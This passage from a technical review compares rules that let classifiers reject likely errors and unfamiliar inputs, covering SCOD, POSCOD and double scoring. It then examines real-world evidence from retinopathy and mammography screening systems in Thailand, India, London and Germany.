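| MSP | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.350 |
| SIRC with norm | 0.295 | 0.330 | 0.325 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.270 | 0.333 | 0.355 |
| Black-box with norm | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| Black-box with residual | 0.204 | 0.308 | 0.461 |
| Loss-based | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.249 |

The black-box rule with the residual was the best on house numbers and the worst on textures. On ImageNet, it beat every other method on five of eight out-of-distribution datasets, while the version with the norm did worse than plain MSP on all eight. A developer would therefore have to know in advance which OOD score suits the new classes that will appear.

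The loss-based version had learned from random web images, which differ from the test images. When the unlabelled mixture contained images from the test collection, this version did best on five of seven collections, even though only a tenth of the mixture was OOD.

### What ID data cannot supply

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, define the problem a little differently. The system must accept at least a share $t$ of ID inputs and, under that constraint, minimise $(1 - \alpha)$ times its selective risk on ID inputs plus $\alpha$ times the share of OOD inputs it accepts. The developer can set $t$ and $\alpha$ without knowing how common OOD inputs will be.

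When the system accepts exactly a share $t$ of ID inputs, its selective risk is the share of ID inputs that it accepts and gets wrong, divided by $t$. Multiplying the whole objective by $t/(1 - \alpha)$ then gives a simple sum of accepted errors and accepted OOD inputs, with a weight on the latter. The ideal system therefore rejects the inputs with the highest values of

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha t}{1 - \alpha} \, \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

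where $r(x)$ is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if the input is ID. This has the same form as the rule by Narasimhan and colleagues, but it also holds for classifiers that don't always pick the most probable class.

Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn this rule from ID data alone if it must succeed for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, except in the trivial case where there is only one selection rule to choose from. In the sensor example, the same training data are compatible with a new class centred on 8 or on −8, and the two cases require rejecting opposite ends of the scale. The proof extends a result by Fang and colleagues on OOD detection. It does not rule out methods that make assumptions about the distributions, such as the known gap that Garov and Chaudhuri consider.

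Their own method, POSCOD, gets the missing information from unlabelled inputs collected in use. Like the loss-based estimator, it trains a second classifier to tell labelled ID inputs from the mixture. An ordinary classifier of this kind can become almost certain that an input came from the labelled set, which is a mistake because the mixture contains ID inputs too. Suppose the two sets are equally large and half of the mixture is OOD. An input that could only be ID is then twice as likely to come from the labelled set, so its probability should never exceed two thirds. POSCOD builds this ceiling into the classifier and learns its height from the data:

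$$P(\text{labelled set} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + |a| + e^{\theta^\top h(x)}}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector with a constant added, and the ceiling is $1/(1 + |a|)$, where $a$ is 0.5 in this example. POSCOD also uses $a$ to calculate the OOD share of the mixture.

The formula is exact if the ID and OOD features follow normal distributions with the same covariance. To recover the OOD share, POSCOD also requires that the OOD distribution contain no ID component, since the learner could not separate such a component from the ID inputs already in the mixture.

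The table gives results for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Each figure is the average of the objective, in per cent, over all required shares of accepted ID inputs, and lower is better. SSB-hard and NINCO contain classes that are hard to distinguish from ImageNet's.

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 |
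| SIRC with residual | 17.49 | 13.43 | 9.20 | 9.54 |
| POSCOD's ratio alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 |
| SIRC with POSCOD's ratio | 14.27 | 12.67 | 8.02 | 10.50 |
| POSCOD | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 |

POSCOD cut the loss by roughly half or more. However, the unlabelled mixture contained images from the same outside collection as the test, while MSP and SIRC with the residual used none from that collection. The results show how much a developer can gain from representative deployment data, but not how POSCOD handles new classes that first appear later.

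The last two rows use the same estimates, so their difference comes from how the rules combine them. Much of that difference seems to come from SIRC's default settings. In another experiment, Franc and colleagues learned the ratio from pure OOD examples and tuned both rules on the test data. The weighted sum then did better than SIRC on SSB-hard (5.88 against 6.59) and slightly worse on NINCO (6.67 against 6.61). It was still clearly better on textures. When existing OOD scores replaced the learned ratio, the weighted sum sometimes did worse than SIRC, so its advantage depends on a good estimate of the ratio.

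### Two thresholds instead of one

A developer can also keep the two scores separate and accept an input only if both are above their thresholds. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) call this double scoring in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. For the sensor, double scoring can match the ideal rule almost exactly, with one threshold rejecting readings near 0 and the other rejecting readings above 4.65.

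The two rules differ on inputs that are moderately suspicious in both ways. Suppose an input has a top posterior of 0.85 and a ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ of 0.1. With the costs used above, the terms are 0.075 and 0.04. Two separate thresholds would accept the input because each term is below 0.1, but the ideal rule rejects it because their sum, 0.115, is above 0.1.

Li, Sha and colleagues propose two measures for double scoring. One of them, DS-F1, is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Recall here is the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly.

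DS-AURC averages the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of ID coverage. Both measures count accepted OOD inputs as errors.

They use these measures to compare ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another and mixes the labels. CutMix slightly raised accuracy and made handwritten digits easier to detect as OOD, but it made errors on CIFAR-100 harder to find. Separate tests do not show which network is better overall. Ordinary training does better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC when the OOD score is KLM, which compares the network's class probabilities with typical ones for each class.

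However, which training method does better depends on the OOD score. With KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images, CutMix had the better DS-F1 (59.8% against 58.3%) and DS-AURC, averaged over four collections very different from CIFAR-100. A joint measure therefore ranks a network together with its scores, and can't show which training method is better in general.

The next table compares MSP alone with MSP plus a second score. In each cell, the first figure is for MSP alone and the second is the best result among the OOD scores tested. DS-AURC is in thousandths. "Near" collections contain classes similar to the known ones, and "far" collections contain very different images. DeiT-B and DINOv3 are vision transformers.

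| Network and ID data | DS-F1, near | DS-F1, far | DS-AURC, near | DS-AURC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 67.4% → 67.7% | 57.0% → 59.2% | 202 → 196 | 368 → 313 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 70.6% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 79.6% | 241 → 226 | 98 → 77 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | 75.4% → 76.8% | 84.4% → 85.3% | 168 → 146 | 48 → 39 |

Li, Sha and colleagues conclude that OOD scores help clearly on far collections and only marginally on near ones. The results for the first two networks support this. With DINOv3, the strongest of the three, DS-F1 rose more on near collections than on far ones, so the small gains on near collections may be partly due to the features of weaker networks. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are for the best of many scores, chosen after the test.

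SURE+, the training recipe that Li, Sha and colleagues propose, combines two kinds of image mixing, a running average of the weights and a method for finding flat minima. With MSP as the only score, it raised ResNet-18's DS-F1 from 67.4% to 70.7% on near collections and from 57.0% to 61.4% on far ones. Accuracy also rose from 77.3% to 81.7%, so part of the gain came from making fewer errors. On ImageNet, SURE+ was usually the best recipe, but with the Mahalanobis score, AugMix had a better DS-AURC on near collections.

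### Are two scores never worse than one?

Li, Sha and colleagues state that double scoring never gives a worse result than single scoring. They prove this by noting that if one threshold is so low that it accepts everything, only the other has any effect. The possible pairs of thresholds therefore include every single-threshold rule, so the best pair can't do worse than the best single threshold on the same data.

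But DS-F1 is computed with thresholds chosen on the test data, using the right answers and the OOD labels. In use, a developer must choose the thresholds beforehand, and adding the second one can then increase errors, as it does with the faulty sensor. Suppose the developer sets both thresholds on healthy sensors and a new class centred on 8. After the fault, the error rate among accepted answers is 41% with the threshold on the top posterior alone and 62% with both.

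Li, Sha and colleagues ran one experiment with thresholds fixed in advance. They chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, then tested those thresholds with handwritten digits as OOD data.

| Rule | F1, thresholds fixed in advance | F1, thresholds chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct alone | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

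Double scoring still came first, but its lead over ReAct was only 1.1 points. Its result was almost 6 points lower than it would have been with the best thresholds for the test. The MSP threshold chosen in advance was 0.93, while the best one for the test was 0.37. ReAct alone, with the right threshold, would have beaten double scoring with thresholds fixed in advance. One pair of datasets can't establish how often double scoring wins in practice.

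Some of the reported test results conflict with the guarantee. The rule treats its two scores alike, so swapping their roles should not change DS-F1. Yet on near collections, DS-F1 was 67.5% with MSP as the error score and ViM as the OOD score, and 47.3% with the roles reversed. MSP alone reached 67.4%. The threshold search may have missed the best pairs when ViM was the error score.

In the same comparison, the black-box plug-in rule with the norm had an AURC nearly identical to that of MSP, and SIRC did slightly better than both. Narasimhan and colleagues reported much larger gains on CIFAR-100, but with different networks, costs and test collections.

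### Invented outliers for text classifiers

The learned rules need examples of OOD inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) have a language model, Llama 3 70B, write them. To get OOD text close to the ID data, they show the model some ID examples and ask for related text outside the known classes. For text very different from the ID data, such as maths problems, the model writes a few examples, then uses them as a guide for more. They filter out invalid and repetitive results.

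They then fine-tune a smaller language model, Llama-2 13B, with three outputs. For online comments, these are "toxic", "not toxic" and "OOD". The table gives FPR95 for this classifier, for the best of four existing scores applied to a two-class version, and for a three-class model trained on real OOD text from the same source as the test data. The two-class model classified 92.0% of ID comments correctly.

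| OOD text | Best existing score | Synthetic OOD text | Real OOD text | ID accuracy with synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 93.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 90.0% |
| Hate-speech data (ToxiGen) | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 89.3% |

Synthetic text worked almost as well as real OOD text for maths problems and less well for film reviews. But the developer has to know roughly what kind of text to ask for. To test this limit, Abbas and colleagues trained a detector on synthetic maths problems and synthetic hate speech, then tried it on programming tasks. It rejected them all at the usual threshold. This is encouraging, though programming tasks are also very unlike online comments.

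The extra class can make the classifier less accurate. In a test on harmful chatbot responses, with other kinds of harm as OOD data, accuracy on ID text fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. A separate detector avoids this problem because the original classifier still chooses the label. With comments as ID data and film reviews as OOD data, using a separate detector kept accuracy at 92.0% and gave an FPR95 of 8.1%, compared with 10.2% for the three-class model.

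Abbas and colleagues also added a separate detector to a reward model, a model that scores a chatbot's answers during training. The reward model picked the better answer in 98% of chat comparisons but only 58% of reasoning comparisons. A detector trained on synthetic text distinguished the two kinds of input with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for one trained on real examples. A developer could use such a detector to identify reasoning tasks and ignore the reward model's scores on them.

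For selective classification, they ranked inputs by the probability of the "OOD" class and removed those with the highest values. A two-class Llama-2 7B model then labelled the rest. With online comments as ID data and ToxiGen as OOD data, removing a fifth of all inputs this way eliminated 60% of the OOD text. Removing the same share with DICE, an energy-based score that uses only the network's most important connections, eliminated 34%. The energy score barely reduced the risk in any of the four dataset pairs they tried.

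This test provides limited evidence about SCOD for two reasons. First, ToxiGen was built for detecting hate speech, so a toxicity classifier could label many of its texts correctly. These texts may be shifted inputs rather than examples of new classes, and rejecting them may remove correct answers. Second, the ranking doesn't include how unsure the classifier is between "toxic" and "not toxic", so it covers only the second term of the ideal rule.

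The three-class model could supply both terms of the weighted sum, so a developer would not need to train another model. Let $p_\perp$ be its probability for "OOD". For an ideal classifier, $p_\perp / (1 - p_\perp)$ is proportional to $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$, where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of the synthetic text. Dividing the larger of the other two probabilities by $1 - p_\perp$ gives the top posterior.

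### Shifted inputs need a better classifier

A rejection rule determines when the classifier outputs a label but doesn't change the label. With the faulty sensor, even a perfect rule could only reject the wrong labels, whereas moving the classifier's cut-off to 3 would correct almost all of them.

Treating shifted inputs as OOD doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the unlabelled data include faulty readings and no new class, so that a method such as POSCOD learns the distribution of faulty readings as $p_{\text{out}}$. With the same costs as before, the ideal rule would now reject the mislabelled A at a reading of 1, but also every other reading above about −1, including practically every B from a healthy sensor. This happens because faulty As and healthy Bs give similar readings, and accepting a faulty reading counts as a mistake even when the classifier labels it correctly.

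## Evidence from clinics and other places of use

A hospital can use a rejection rule to decide which scans a doctor should check. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores for this purpose on six collections of medical images: colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal CT slices, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. The task was misclassification detection on each collection's own test images.

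The nine scores included MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, ensembles of three networks, and TrustScore, which compares an image's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the nearest other class. None of the others consistently beat MSP. TrustScore did well on some collections but poorly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly.

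For the X-rays and retinal photographs, the researchers set the cut-off for disease so that the classifier flagged 20% of the healthy validation images. With this cut-off, the classifier does not always give the more probable answer, so they replaced MSP with the probability of the answer it gave.

The ensembles made fewer errors than single networks, with accuracy on the CT slices, for example, rising from 90.2% to 92.1%. But they did not consistently rank their errors better. Bernhardt and colleagues chose AUROC partly to separate these two effects, whereas Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC because it combines them. A hospital that can run three networks may still want the ensemble, since it leaves fewer errors to find.

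Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that better OOD detection does not necessarily bring better error detection. They did not measure OOD detection themselves, but relied on earlier papers for evidence that scores such as DUQ, which uses distances from class centres, improve it. They also struggled to train DUQ on two of the collections. On ultrasound scans, its accuracy was 56%, compared with 74% for the ordinary network. Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the same conclusion because they measured performance on both tasks using the same networks.

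The scores worked to some extent, with an AUROC above 75% on every collection. But at a threshold that rejects 20% of correct answers, a high share of errors went undetected in most collections. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 scans correctly. That threshold sends 180 correctly labelled scans to a doctor. If it also catches 60 of the 100 errors, the doctor reviews 240 scans to correct 60 errors, and the other 40 go undetected.

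This test is a benchmark built from field data, like the hospital and wildlife tests in FD-Shifts. Every image has a label, and no patient's care depends on the result. To find out what problems a rejection causes, we need studies of systems in use.

### Photographs turned away in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors do not find it early. Google developed a classifier that detects it in photographs of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in eleven Thai clinics.

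The system rejected photographs below a set level of quality. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

A dim photograph of a healthy eye is a shifted input, like the snowy cat. The quality filter rejects it whether or not the classifier would have labelled it correctly, as an OOD detector that rejects shifted inputs would. This protects patients when the darkness hides signs of disease, but it also rejects photographs that the classifier could have labelled correctly.

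Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing the images, and were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed no disease. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, so unnecessary referrals also used up scarce appointments. When the new system accepted a photograph, it could give a result in less than ten minutes, compared with a wait of up to ten weeks under the old procedure.

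The researchers then changed what happened after a rejection. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of the system referring those patients automatically. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. In terms of Chow's rule, it lowered the rejection cost $c$ without changing the classifier or the filter. A strict filter is easier to justify when a specialist reviews each rejected image than when the patient has to miss a day's work.

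### The same kind of filter in India

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) later studied Google's system in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. They sampled 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients it had screened in the state of Tamil Nadu, and three ophthalmologists graded one photograph from each patient.

The system marked 947 of the photographs (20.9%) as ungradable, while the ophthalmologists marked 596 (13.1%). It therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that the doctors could grade. It detected retinopathy serious enough for a referral (moderate or worse) in 674 photographs, fewer than it rejected for poor image quality.

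If the system rejected a photograph, staff could try again, taking up to three photographs of each eye. If none was good enough, they used drops to widen the pupil and tried again. They referred patients to an ophthalmologist if the system still could not grade an eye. The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger patients.

Among photographs that could be graded, the system recognised 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases, the two most advanced stages of retinopathy. It graded four such cases as moderate, but those patients were still referred. In a broader group that also included patients with diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, the system failed to refer 3.7%, or about 15 of 398.

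The developers set the quality filter to favour accuracy on the photographs it accepted, so the system achieved these results partly by rejecting other photographs. The true error rate may also be higher, because Brant and colleagues included only photographs on which all three ophthalmologists agreed. This probably removed some of the most ambiguous ones, the equivalents of the dog-like cat.

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that a system detects, was 95.9% for the broader group in India. In an earlier prospective trial of 7,651 images in Thailand, it was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for local retina specialists. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accept that the trial supports the system's accuracy but call the expected savings in staff time "implied but unproven".

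The rejection rate also depends on the filter's design. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (2025) compares two other retinopathy systems on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 438 patients (25.5%) and gave them no result. RetCAD flagged one or both eyes of 120 patients (7.0%) for exclusion but still scored those eyes. A doctor can use such a score with caution, but a busy clinic might overlook the warning.

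### What doctors found in patients with ungradable images

We can judge whether rejecting an image was worthwhile only if we know what was wrong with the patient. Two screening programmes that did not use AI provide some evidence.

*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012) follows 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 28.4% had new photographs that were also ungradable, 61.6% had no retinopathy, and 10.0% had some.

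In the United States, *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018) reports diagnoses for 799 patients who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable result. Doctors recorded severe retinopathy in 0.6%, proliferative retinopathy in 2.6% and macular oedema in 2.9%. Another 24.0% had retinopathy of unrecorded severity, so the true share with sight-threatening disease could be higher.

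Most of these patients apparently had no disease that needed urgent treatment, but a programme that ignored them would have missed some who did. The figures can't show how many of Google's rejections were unnecessary, because an automatic filter may not reject the same photographs as a human grader.

### An old threshold on new scanners in London

Rejecting poor images does not help when the images look fine but the classifier responds to them differently. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues found such a shift when they ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The system analysed 9,266 cases alongside normal screening, and its results did not affect anyone's care.

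In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and the programme recalls women with suspicious findings for further tests. Kelly and colleagues had set the AI's threshold for recommending a recall using data from about 2016, but the trial began in late 2023. After about two weeks, they saw that the AI was flagging far too many women, so they raised the threshold.

| Screening service | Period | Recall rate, AI | Recall rate, first human reader |
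|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| 1 | New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | Original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | New threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The AI ranked the new cases as well as the older ones, with an AUROC of 98% on both for separating breasts with cancer from those without. Similarly, the sensor fault left the order of the readings intact but made the old cut-off wrong. However, the new cases included only 73 cancers, so a moderate decline in ranking could have gone unnoticed.

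Newer scanners explain part of the shift. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model by the same manufacturer. The human readers had also become more selective since 2016, which widened the gap between their recall rate and the AI's.

Kelly and colleagues did not yet know which women had cancer when they reset the threshold, so they used the recall rate as a guide, aiming to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The AI met this target at the first service, but at the second its rate was still more than five points above the first reader's.

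The developers also gave the system fixed rules for refusing cases, such as those with breast implants or missing views. If the AI replaced one of the two human readers, a second human would still have to read these cases. In a simulation on older data, this replacement reduced initial human reads by 46% instead of the expected half. It also caused more disagreements between readers, which raised the number of extra reads needed to settle them by 60%. Total reading time still fell by 32%.

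*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) found much larger problems with the accuracy of retinopathy systems in India. Sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% across the systems, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that a system clears, ranged from 14.3% to 96.0%. The system that did best on most measures had a sensitivity of 68.3%, so it missed almost a third of the cases. We cannot tell from these figures alone whether a shift caused the errors, since some of the systems may have been weak to begin with or had badly chosen thresholds.

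### A German system that labels only the clearest cases

Misclassification detection comes closest to practical use in Vara MG, a German mammography system. It labels an examination as normal or highly suspicious only when its confidence is high, and leaves the rest unlabelled. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied its use at 12 screening sites. For 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists read the images with the system's help.

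| Result from the system | Examinations | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 154,891 (59.4%) | 16 seconds |
| No label | 101,889 (39.1%) | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | 3,959 (1.5%) | 99 seconds |

Radiologists still read every examination, so a missing label caused no extra visit or delay. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the system rated it highly suspicious, the system showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

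The system also made confident errors. Radiologists found cancer in 20 of the women whose examinations it had labelled normal, or about 1.3 in every 10,000. All 20 cancers would have been missed at that screening if the label had been final. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that even if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, screening with the system would have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, with a 15% lower recall rate.

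The 20 known errors are a minimum, because radiologists may have missed other cancers in the same group. Seeing the "normal" label might have made them less careful. The system also analysed the images of women in the comparison group, but the radiologists who read them did not see the results. In that group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the system classified as normal, or about 2.3 in every 10,000, nearly twice the rate in the group with AI support.

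The comparison is weak evidence that the label influenced the radiologists. It depends on only 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with the system, so the two groups may have differed from the start. To test the effect properly, researchers could randomly hide the label on some of the examinations that the system classifies as normal.

### Errors and new classes that nobody counted

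The measured error rate of a system in use depends on how long researchers wait for errors to be discovered. In the older British data, Google's mammography system had a sensitivity of 91.3% when Kelly and colleagues counted only cancers that the original screening had found, which left out any it had missed. When they also counted cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months, sensitivity fell to 54.1%. Some of those later cancers may not have been visible in the original images, so the lower figure may overstate the number of avoidable errors.

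Errors are hard to measure when a disease is rare, even with complete follow-up. Kelly and colleagues estimate that they would need 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure sensitivity to within five percentage points in any one group of women. A hospital could therefore use a faulty threshold for months before anyone noticed the problem from the missed cancers.

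There is even less evidence about new-class inputs in running systems. In India, Brant and colleagues did not exclude patients with other eye diseases, such as blocked blood vessels in the retina, but they did not count them separately. The classifier grades only retinopathy and macular oedema, so their results cannot show how often it was used on patients with other diseases or what labels it gave them. The fixed rules in the London trial remove some unusual cases, such as women with breast implants, but only kinds the developers anticipated.

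Benchmarks can't show how often new-class inputs occur in use, because their makers decide how many to include. For example, the wildlife test in FD-Shifts measures how well scores detect species that researchers held back from training, but not how often an unknown species appears on camera. That rate matters when a developer sets the cost weights in a rule that rejects both errors and new classes.

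A clinic could estimate the rate by asking doctors to check a random sample of all images, including those the system accepted with high confidence. The Indian programme already checked the system's grades on a sample of about 400 images each quarter. The same doctors could also record every disease that the classifier has no label for.
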